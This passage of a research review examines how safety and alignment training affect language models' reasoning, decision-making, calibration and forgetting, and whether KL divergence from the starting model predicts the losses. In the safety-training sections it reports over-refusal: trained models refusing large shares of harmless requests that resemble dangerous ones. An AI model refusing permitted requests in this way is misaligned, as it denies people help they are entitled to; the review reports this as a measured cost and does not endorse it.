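They then trained two models of similar size on each other's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost half a point of average reasoning accuracy after training on its own data, but 22.6 points after training on data that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had generated in the same way. The DeepSeek model is the weaker reasoner, which could account for some of this, but it also lost accuracy when it trained on Qwen's data. This is the strongest evidence here that training on unfamiliar text itself harms reasoning.

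Training on unfamiliar text doesn't always harm reasoning, though. Lee and colleagues measured each dataset's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, under the model before safety training. For Qwen3-1.7B, safety data the model generated itself had a perplexity of 1.55, while STAR-1 had 7.35. Yet the model's average reasoning score was 65.02 after training on STAR-1, compared with 64.87 before.

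Training on familiar text can also harm reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to some of them. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated their method but trained all the weights, and compared it with training on SafeChain's answers, which the model had not written itself. The table gives the change in average reasoning accuracy, in points. The two research groups used partly different tests.

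| Model | Borrowed answers, all weights (Fu and colleagues) | Own answers, all weights (Fu and colleagues) | Own answers, LoRA (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −12.7 | −7.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.1 | −3.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −1.4 | −3.6 | +3.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.5 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

When all the weights were trained, scores fell by an average of 4.5 points with borrowed answers and 3.5 with the model's own answers. This gap understates the advantage of the model's own answers, because they also made every model safer than the borrowed ones did. Even so, using them did not fully prevent the drop in scores. LoRA came closer to preventing it, but with less improvement in safety. After training on its own answers, Qwen3-0.6B still responded harmfully to 40% of the prompts in one test with LoRA, compared with 8% when all the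 weights were trained.

Fu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning is spread too widely because it weights every token equally, including the many that have little to do with whether the model refuses. When they compared a model told to refuse with the same model without that instruction, the two differed most in the first ten tokens of an answer and much less after about thirty. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 80% of the training signal is in about 8% of tokens, and attributes damage to general abilities to style changes unrelated to safety. When Fu and colleagues instead trained on answers the model produced during training, with a signal for each token, the average loss fell to 0.4 points.

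Lee and colleagues also tested limiting deviation directly. For harmless prompts, they replaced the usual imitation loss with a forward KL term that kept Qwen3-0.6B close to its reference model. Its average reasoning score rose from 43.97 to 45.5, slightly above the 44.95 it had before safety training, and the model also became safer. This result is from only one small model.

### Safety training with rewards

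*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. After a short warm-up on 100 written examples, the model generated its own answers to harmful prompts. GPT-4o scored them on whether the reasoning recognized the danger, whether any of the text was harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer offered useful advice. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but they depend on GPT-4o's judgement rather than a fixed check.

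The same training included maths, coding and general-knowledge tasks with their own rewards, and it adjusted any safety update that conflicted with progress on them. Sun and colleagues compared the result with fine-tuning on STAR-1 and with reinforcement learning on a single safety reward. The scores are averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge:

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Before | STAR-1 fine-tuning | Single safety reward | SAVeR² |
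|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.94 | 43.45 | 44.21 | 47.39 |
| 7B | 65.50 | 61.46 | 61.75 | 64.82 |
| 14B | 73.35 | 68.70 | 72.49 | 73.84 |

Under SAVeR², the average scores changed little, rising slightly for two models and falling by 0.68 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. Scores on individual tests changed more. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a difference of ten problems. The 14B model lost 3 points on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but the only general-ability score they report for it is MMLU, which fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

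The models practised reasoning during safety training, so these results don't show that safety training alone leaves reasoning unharmed. Without the reasoning tasks, the 7B model scored 90.60 on MATH500 instead of 93.06, and 30.13 on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.73. The runs with a single safety reward lost between 0.9 and 3.8 points, and are probably a better guide to the effect of reinforcement learning for safety on its own.

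Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which the reasoning tests don't measure. One trained version, whose safety scores match those in the main comparison, refused 48% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 5% for the original model. When Sun and colleagues added requests of this kind to the training, the rate fell to 22%.

Sun and colleagues measured KL divergence from the starting model at each token. It was high throughout the answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones. A model can therefore move far from its reference where its behaviour has to change and stay close to it elsewhere. An average KL over safety prompts alone would greatly overstate how far such a model had moved on mathematics.

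### How much of the safety tax is avoidable

The largest losses came mostly from heavy training. Huang et al. and Xie et al. used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, five times as high as Lee et al. and Fu et al. did. Much of that training was probably unnecessary. Xie et al. found that s1.1-7B responded safely to 98.2% of harmful prompts after training on ten STAR-1 examples, almost the same share as after 1,000. But after those ten examples, the model answered only 30% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, down from 100%.

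Developers can avoid most of the loss in reasoning scores from safety training in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues used rewritten DirectRefusal data and a form of LoRA to raise the safety of s1.1-7B from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning average rose from 57.8 to 59.2. The Qwen3-8B results and the averages under SAVeR² also show little or no loss.

The methods that made models under 2 billion parameters much safer often still lowered their scores by several points. At 32 billion parameters, the s1.1 model trained on rewritten data remained 8.3 points below its starting average, though none of these groups tried LoRA or self-generated refusals at that size. The only evidence for larger models is a single knowledge test on one model.

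## Does alignment training change how models handle decisions?

Alignment training changes models' decisions in several ways, only some of which make the decisions worse. "Decision-making" covers at least four abilities in this literature: predicting what people will choose, choosing well between risky options, having confidence that matches accuracy, and keeping several options open when a fixed choice would be a mistake. Evidence about one ability doesn't settle the others. For example, a model can predict people's choices badly because it chooses more sensibly than they do.

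The main studies compare models before and after training, but they don't relate the changes to a measured KL divergence from a reference model. Any link between these changes and how far the model moved from its reference is therefore an inference.

### Predicting what people choose

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. "Aligned" here covers any model that has gone through post-training, typically SFT followed by RLHF or DPO. They tested how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

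- **Bargaining (1,788 decisions).** Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. If they never agree, both get nothing.
- **Persuasion (3,180 decisions).** Over 20 rounds, a seller makes claims about the quality of a product, and the person decides whether to buy it.
- **Negotiation (1,182 decisions).** A buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The person can accept, reject or deal with someone else.
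- **Repeated matrix games (3,900 decisions).** The person plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of Battle of the Sexes, in which both players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes.

Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject". They calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's actual decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left a pair of models out of a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted decisions, or if both correlations were below 0.3. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The last two rows of the table show two further tests.

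| Setting | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won the main comparison by 9.7 to 1, but they received plain text while aligned models received their usual chat format. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, so the difference in format didn't create their advantage, although the original ratio may overstate it. Across ten versions of the prompt, including one that asked for a prediction of what a human would do, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. But they needed a structured prompt, and when the researchers removed the partly completed data field at the end, base models often put less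 than 10% of their probability on the permitted decisions.

The advantage of base models also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Early work found the opposite pattern on ability tests, where larger models lost less.

Aligned models did better than base models when there was no history to take into account. They won by 4.1 to 1 on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and won on all 12 types of game in that set. They also won by 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. The same reversal appeared within bargaining games, where aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

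Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people ought to choose from how they do choose. Human raters reward answers that seem fair, cooperative and sensible, so alignment training makes a model assign higher probability to such behaviour. In a one-off game, people often behave roughly as theory recommends. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The aligned models' predictions correlated with that equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Over many rounds, people bluff, hold grudges and retaliate, and aligned models underestimate how often they do so.

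The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that people retaliate 30% of the time and cooperate 70% of the time. If raters' approval raises the reward for cooperation above the reward for retaliation by β, the KL coefficient, the best policy gives retaliation a probability of only about 14%. Shapira and colleagues cite this theory but didn't vary β.

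A model can predict people's decisions badly and still make good decisions itself. Suppose a bargainer in the last round is so annoyed by an offer of $10 out of $100 that they reject it and get nothing. A model that gave acceptance a 90% probability would have predicted poorly, but in the bargainer's place it would have been $10 better off by accepting.

Shapira and colleagues also argue that catastrophic forgetting can't be the main cause, because a model that had lost ability would do worse everywhere. This rules out only a uniform loss, and the losses in arithmetic and knowledge tests weren't uniform. Aligned models did worse precisely when they had to use a history of earlier rounds, so some of them may have become worse at using it. The researchers list the use of history as one possible source of the base models' advantage.

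### Choosing under risk

The lottery result shows that aligned models are better at predicting people's choices between gambles, but it doesn't show that they make better choices themselves. One way to judge a model's own choices is to check whether they are consistent. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tests for the certainty effect, among other biases. In one version, the first choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and the second is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory, someone who prefers the $4,000 gamble in one case should prefer it in the other, however much they dislike risk. Yet many people choose the $4,000 gamble in the first case and the certain $3,000 in the second.

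The bias score is how much more often a model picks the $3,000 option when that option is certain. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for an instruction-tuned successor and 0.67 for a later version trained with RLHF. For Mistral-7B, instruction tuning raised it from 0.03 to 0.29. The tuned GPT-3 models also became more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable, even though they answered more of the logic questions correctly. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which adding an inferior option changes the choice between the other two.

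A base model's score of zero doesn't show that it was choosing rationally. When Itzhak and colleagues asked the original GPT-3 to choose between products, it picked the last one almost every time, whatever the product was. When they gave the base Mistral a few unrelated example questions to show it the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's 0.29 without examples. The tendency was apparently already in the base model, and tuning may only have made it visible. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) supports this reading, reporting that models mostly kept their pretraining biases even after fine-tuning on different instruction datasets.

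Alignment can also change how much risk a model takes. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on questions and answers about being harmless, helpful and honest. They used about 60 pairs for each quality, with a quarter of the data set aside for validation. They then offered each model $10 and asked how much it would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all.

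| Training data | Average investment |
|---|---|
| None | $6.98 |
| Harmless | $5.00 |
| Helpful | $4.98 |
| All three qualities | $1.82 |

When asked directly about its attitude to risk, the model trained on all three qualities described itself as risk-averse about 98% of the time. The original model's attitude is less clear, because the paper calls it mostly risk-neutral in one place and mostly risk-loving in another.

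Investing less is reasonable here because the bet has an expected gain of zero. Someone who cares only about average returns has no reason to prefer one amount over another, and someone who dislikes risk should invest nothing. Another result is harder to explain as a reasonable preference. When Ouyang, Yun and Zheng told the models to be risk-loving, the one trained on all three qualities still invested the least, so it followed the instruction less fully than the others.

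The models also read companies' earnings calls and judged whether each company planned to raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The original model's average score was 0.124, and its scores helped predict actual spending two quarters later. Training on any one quality improved the predictions. After training on all three, the average fell to 0.001 and the scores were no longer a statistically significant predictor of spending. This looks more like a loss of useful judgement. Accuracy on a general problem-solving test still rose from 28% to 36%, though that change was not statistically significant.

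This result comes from one small model and a very narrow dataset, so it doesn't show that alignment always leads to caution. In the same paper, 30 released models were tested, and each model's average investment fell between $0.71 and the full $10. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that the Llama and OLMo models it tested took more risk than standard accounts of human preferences predict.

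### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 70% confident on each of 100 questions, it should get about 70 of them right. If it gets only 55 right, it is overconfident. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from medical exam questions. Of the answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96%, 93% were correct. When GPT-3.5 was about as confident, only 55% were correct.

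This compares two different models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared one model before and after alignment. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. After post-training, it was less well calibrated, although its average exam score had hardly changed.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 said "Paris" in some form, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. Across more than 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained further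 with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, and worse calibrated than the base and SFT models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods it compared.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory explains why the training objective matters. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a model, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Pretraining and SFT penalize the model for giving low probability to the correct text, and the average penalty is smallest when the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. If training instead gives one point for each correct answer, splitting the answers 60–40 scores 0.52 points on average, while always answering A scores 0.60. The reward therefore favours a model that always answers A, and repeated sampling then shows 100% confidence in an answer that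 is right 60% of the time.

A KL penalty limits this shift. If the reference model answers A 60% of the time, the best policy answers A about 92% of the time with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and about 65% of the time with a coefficient of 1. So in theory, a model allowed to move further from a calibrated reference becomes more overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they compared training methods, not KL coefficients.

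Calibration can also get worse without any training. The same base models were well calibrated on maths questions when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples. The weights hadn't changed, so deviation from a reference model can't have been the cause.

Much of the lost calibration seems recoverable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used pretrained models to rescale the confidence of post-trained ones. For a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SFT and DPO, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on medical questions from 25.2 to 5.4 percentage points. It also reduced GPT-4o's gap from 21.2 to 7.0 points, using the much smaller Gemma-3-12B.

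### Keeping options open

Sampling can't reveal a model's uncertainty if the model gives the same answer every time. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers counted as the same. On those questions, disagreement between samples was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did slightly better than chance.

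Liu then compared models before and after alignment. In Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with uniform answers was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned one. In another model family, the share rose from 0.0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, which also uses DPO, so the recipe matters more than whether it includes DPO. The figures also depend heavily on how one decides whether two answers are the same. Liu mainly measured overlap in wording, but comparing meaning instead raised the 40% figure to 79%.

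Liu concludes that a KL penalty isn't enough to prevent uniform answers, because models trained with one still give them. But the experiments didn't vary the penalty or measure divergence from the reference model, so they can't show whether a stronger penalty would have preserved more variety.

Uniform answers are harmless when a question has one right answer and the model knows it. They cost more in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama-3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and a game of hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors it played the move that beat the model's most likely one, and in hide-and-seek it searched the most likely hiding place. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage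 lost:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

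Every aligned version did worse than its base model. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. In a separate test, they strongly favoured 7 when asked for a random number from 0 to 10. The base models favoured it slightly too, so alignment probably strengthened an existing bias.

Unlike the shift in risk preference, this is a loss of decision-making ability, because the rules of the game define which results are better. But the test is demanding, because real opponents can't normally see a model's probabilities, and a model that can run code could use a random number generator to choose its move.

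The Tülu results also show that a model can vary the wording of a long answer and still nearly always choose the same hiding place. The recipe produced very few uniform answers in Liu's test, but it made a Llama model of the same size highly predictable in hide-and-seek.

The scores of the 8-billion-parameter model got worse at each stage of the Tülu recipe. We would expect this if greater distance from the base model did more damage, though West and Potts didn't measure distance. At both sizes, more than half of the fall in hide-and-seek performance between the base model and the DPO model happened during SFT, so a KL divergence measured from the SFT model would leave out the change that came with most of the fall.

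## Does distance from the starting model predict how much is lost?

In one small image-classification experiment, KL divergence from the starting model predicted almost exactly how much a network forgot. In language models the relation is weaker, and two research groups found cases where models that had moved less from the starting model lost more ability. A link can be proved only for very small changes, and only on the prompts where the KL was measured.

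### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Suppose a model answers a certain share of a set of prompts correctly, and training then changes it. The total variation between the old and new models is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of possible answers. The correct answers are one such set, so the success rate can't fall by more than the total variation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total variation in turn:

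fall in success rate ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

KL here means the divergence over whole answers, in nats, averaged over the same prompts as the success rate. The inequality holds for either direction of KL. At a KL of 0.02 nats, the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points, and at 0.5 nats by at most 50. At 2 nats or more, the inequality no longer limits how far the success rate can fall.

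Some changes do almost as much harm as the bound permits. If a question has two possible answers and the model's chance of choosing the right one falls from 55% to 45%, the KL is 0.02 nats and the loss is 10 points. But a large KL can also come with no loss, as in the earlier example of a stock opening sentence.

The guarantee quickly becomes useless as answers get longer. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound for KL per token. For answers of up to 500 tokens, the average KL must be at most 0.00004 nats per token to guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points. Training usually moves models much further. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats was four times the level at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the possible loss.

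The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the average. If no training prompts are in French, a model could in principle answer all of them exactly as its reference does, for a KL of zero, and still answer every French question with nonsense. Including a few French questions would help only slightly. If they make up one prompt in a hundred and the average KL is 0.02 nats, the KL on French questions could be as high as 2 nats, and the model could have lost its French completely.

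Luo and colleagues object that the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning measures divergence on prompts from the current task, while the loss of an earlier ability depends on how the model's answers to earlier prompts change. KL on the current task is a good substitute for KL on earlier prompts only if the two sets of prompts are similar. *CRISP* (2026), which describes a method for making models reason more concisely, uses Pinsker's inequality to derive what it calls bounded forgetting. This bound has the same limitation because it depends on the final training loss, so it limits change only on prompts like those in training.

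Only experiments can show whether KL divergence on training prompts predicts losses on unrelated tasks. If it does, the reason must lie in how neural networks learn.

### Digits and clothing

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whatever method trained it. They call this an "empirical forgetting law." Testing it takes many training runs, which would require a lot of compute with a large language model, so they did most of the testing on a small network that classifies images.

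The network had two tasks. In FashionMNIST, it identified items of clothing. In ParityMNIST, it received an image of a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, any even digit was correct. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on 500 images from each task. They then trained it further on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at FashionMNIST.

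They chose the parity task because a network can be completely right in many different ways, just as a language model can solve a maths problem in many different wordings. For SFT, they used three ways of labelling the images. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and the odd digits 0.10 in total. This is how far each labelling would move it:

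| Labels for even digits | Probabilities after perfect training | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.0 on 0 | 1.71 nats |
| 0 or 4 at random | 0.5 on each | 1.02 nats |
| Closest correct labelling | 0.2 on each even digit | 0.11 nats |

All three would give perfect accuracy. (The example uses reverse KL because forward KL would be infinite for all three.)

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained networks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. They rewarded any digit of the right parity. They varied the learning rate and length of training, and included checkpoints saved partway through, which gave them about 500 results for each method.

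They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains, so a perfect predictor would have an R² of 1. They calculated the output measures on digit images only.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs: forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs: reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Outputs: total variation | 0.80 |
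| Outputs: L2 distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights: L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights: L2 distance, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights: spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Internal activations: L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Internal activations: L2 distance | 0.55 |

The "always 0" and "0 or 4" labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, the results for both labellings and for reinforcement learning fell on the same curve.

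KL seems to capture more than the amount of training. KL and forgetting both grow during training, and many of the results come from successive checkpoints of the same run, so the amount of training alone could make them correlate. But the distance the weights move also tends to grow during training, and it predicted forgetting much less well. Forward KL did slightly better than reverse KL, the direction that RLHF penalizes, but a gap of 0.03 on one small task is not much reason to prefer it.

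Similarly, individual training steps that produced a larger KL change on digits tended to push the weights more in the direction that increases errors on clothing.

### The oracle test

To test whether distance itself matters, Shenfeld and colleagues changed it deliberately. For each digit image, they calculated the label distribution closest in KL to the starting network's own that gave probability only to correct labels. The result excludes the wrong labels and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, as in the last row of the first table. They called it the oracle distribution and used labels drawn from it for ordinary SFT.

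The resulting networks forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning and had the best trade-off of any method in the experiment. In a further test, they used SFT to train one network on the outputs of another that had learned by reinforcement learning. The second network matched the first on both tasks, within noise. The choice of algorithm apparently mattered less than the answers the network learned to give. (Reinforcement learning had done well because it tends to end close to where it starts.)

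This is much better evidence of causation than the curve, because only the labels changed, while the images, the training objective and the standard for a correct answer stayed the same. But the oracle labels differ from the others in more than distance. In the first phase of training, the network learned from digit labels chosen at random from those of the right parity. The oracle labels nearly match what it learned then, while labelling every even digit 0 contradicts most of it. With the oracle labels, the network has less to unlearn and gets smaller corrections during training, which might reduce forgetting even if the distance between its outputs doesn't matter. The poor results for weight changes count against the simplest version of this explanation but don't rule the explanation out.

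Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain how a large KL shift on one task disrupts another.

### The same test in a language model

The language-model experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. In separate runs, Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either SFT or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For SFT on maths and chemistry, they used solutions written by other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests covering knowledge, truthfulness, common sense, instruction following and programming.

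KL again predicted forgetting, but the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.96 in the small network. The researchers attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Noise probably explains some of it, since KL over long answers is hard to estimate. But the fit would also get worse if KL were only one of several influences on forgetting, and this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

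Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the chemistry questions by SFT. Larger models started with better general abilities but still could not do well on chemistry without losing some of them. This comparison covered learning and forgetting but not KL, so the evidence for the forgetting law in language models comes from one 3-billion-parameter model. They say that the law's behaviour in the largest models is unknown.

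### Tests by other groups

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the relation on two smaller models at about the same time. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering academic questions (MMLU) or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They used three methods: SFT on supplied answers, SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written itself, and GRPO. They estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the trained task. Each cell of the table gives the loss on the other tasks, in points, followed by the KL:

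| Model and training task | SFT, supplied answers | SFT, own answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.2 (KL 61.1) | 6.9 (KL 52.4) | 1.6 (KL 2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 (KL 48.4) | 34.6 (KL 39.3) | 0.3 (KL 4.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 (KL 1254.7) | 25.3 (KL 796.7) | −0.6 (KL 70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 (KL 47.8) | 3.0 (KL 25.0) | 0.6 (KL 1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 (KL 9.2) | 14.0 (KL 3.0) | 0.5 (KL 0.4) |
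| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 (KL 846.6) | 19.5 (KL 896.1) | 0.9 (KL 34.9) |

The correlation between KL and loss across all 18 results was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. This gives an R² of about 0.27. Comparing ranks instead of raw values gives a correlation of 0.54, so the very large Countdown values don't explain the low correlation.

Much of the correlation comes from the difference between GRPO and SFT. GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.37. Between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the lower KL lost more in four of the six rows. So KL separated GRPO, which forgot little, from the two kinds of SFT, which forgot a lot, but it predicted poorly which kind of SFT would forget more.

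The loss that came with a given KL value also varied widely between tasks. Llama moved 70.6 nats when GRPO trained it on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen moved 3.0 nats when it trained on its own MMLU answers and lost 14 points. Answer length may explain part of this difference, since KL adds up over tokens. A developer couldn't assume that a KL value that was safe on one task would be safe on another.

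Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, ran a test on larger models and got some results in the opposite direction. They taught models new facts from documents, using either 5,000 invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew or 3,226 biomedical texts. They then compared the KL per token on the training documents with the losses in instruction following and competition mathematics. These are the correlations:

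| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news stories, models that moved further tended to lose more, but on the biomedical texts, three of the four correlations between distance and loss were negative. Padmanabhan and colleagues say this challenges the forgetting law, but note that each correlation rests on only six results. With six results, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, which left less variation to predict. Llama's instruction-following score, for example, was unchanged after ordinary fine-tuning on them.

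So this test is weak evidence against the law, and the positive correlations are equally weak evidence for it. The test also used a slightly different measure from Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. They measured how the model's answers to prompts had changed, while KL on a document reflects how its predictions for that text have changed.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better predictor of which abilities a model would lose. Across seven tests, the more a score had risen during the model's original post-training, the more it tended to fall after fine-tuning on new documents. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth, Qwen3-8B. Llama's instruction-following score, for example, rose from 15.6 to 85.3 in post-training, then fell to 68.1 after fine-tuning on the news stories. Part of this correlation is built in, because the rise and the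 fall are both calculated from the same post-trained score, but gains of that size are unlikely to be noise. By contrast, KL gives one number for a whole training run, so it can't predict that a model will lose its mathematical ability but keep its general knowledge.

### Larger and later studies

*TMS* (2026) reports that KL on new-task prompts predicts forgetting, with SFT high on both and GRPO low on both. This agrees with the earlier results, but the difference is again mainly between training methods. Some later papers rely on the law without testing it independently, so counting them as replications would overstate the evidence. *GFT* (2026) uses KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) includes the "KL-forgetting law" among its theory's assumptions.

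A more useful comparison keeps the training method the same. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with GRPO, using two optimizers (the algorithms that turn error signals into weight updates). As in the image experiment, forgetting was more closely associated with forward KL than with the learning rate or the accumulated change in the weights.

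But these models lost very little ability. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models, the average score on six unrelated benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +0.4 points, and in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B it rose slightly. An association within such a narrow range is weak evidence that a developer could use KL to predict a serious loss.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports serious losses. Two SFT runs on Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1.03 points apart on the new task of using software tools, but 9.27 points apart on earlier abilities, because they used different learning rates and batch sizes. The researchers looked for a way to detect such losses without testing the earlier abilities. They tried three measures of how far the weights had moved, in absolute and relative terms, and the loss on the new task. None of them distinguished the runs with severe forgetting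 from the others.

This supports the finding that weight changes predict forgetting poorly, and extends it to a model with 7 billion parameters. KL on the new task could be the missing warning sign, but Joshi and colleagues don't list it among their signals. Measuring it on their runs would be a good test of the forgetting law, because the runs used the same data and reached similar scores on the new task but forgot very different amounts.

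### Does distance cause the loss in large models?

Researchers can test this by using a KL penalty to hold a model closer to its starting point and checking whether it keeps more of its abilities. Several studies have varied the strength of this penalty. Lin and colleagues found that higher KL coefficients partly reduced forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a penalty greatly reduced forgetting in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, though the stronger settings also reduced learning.

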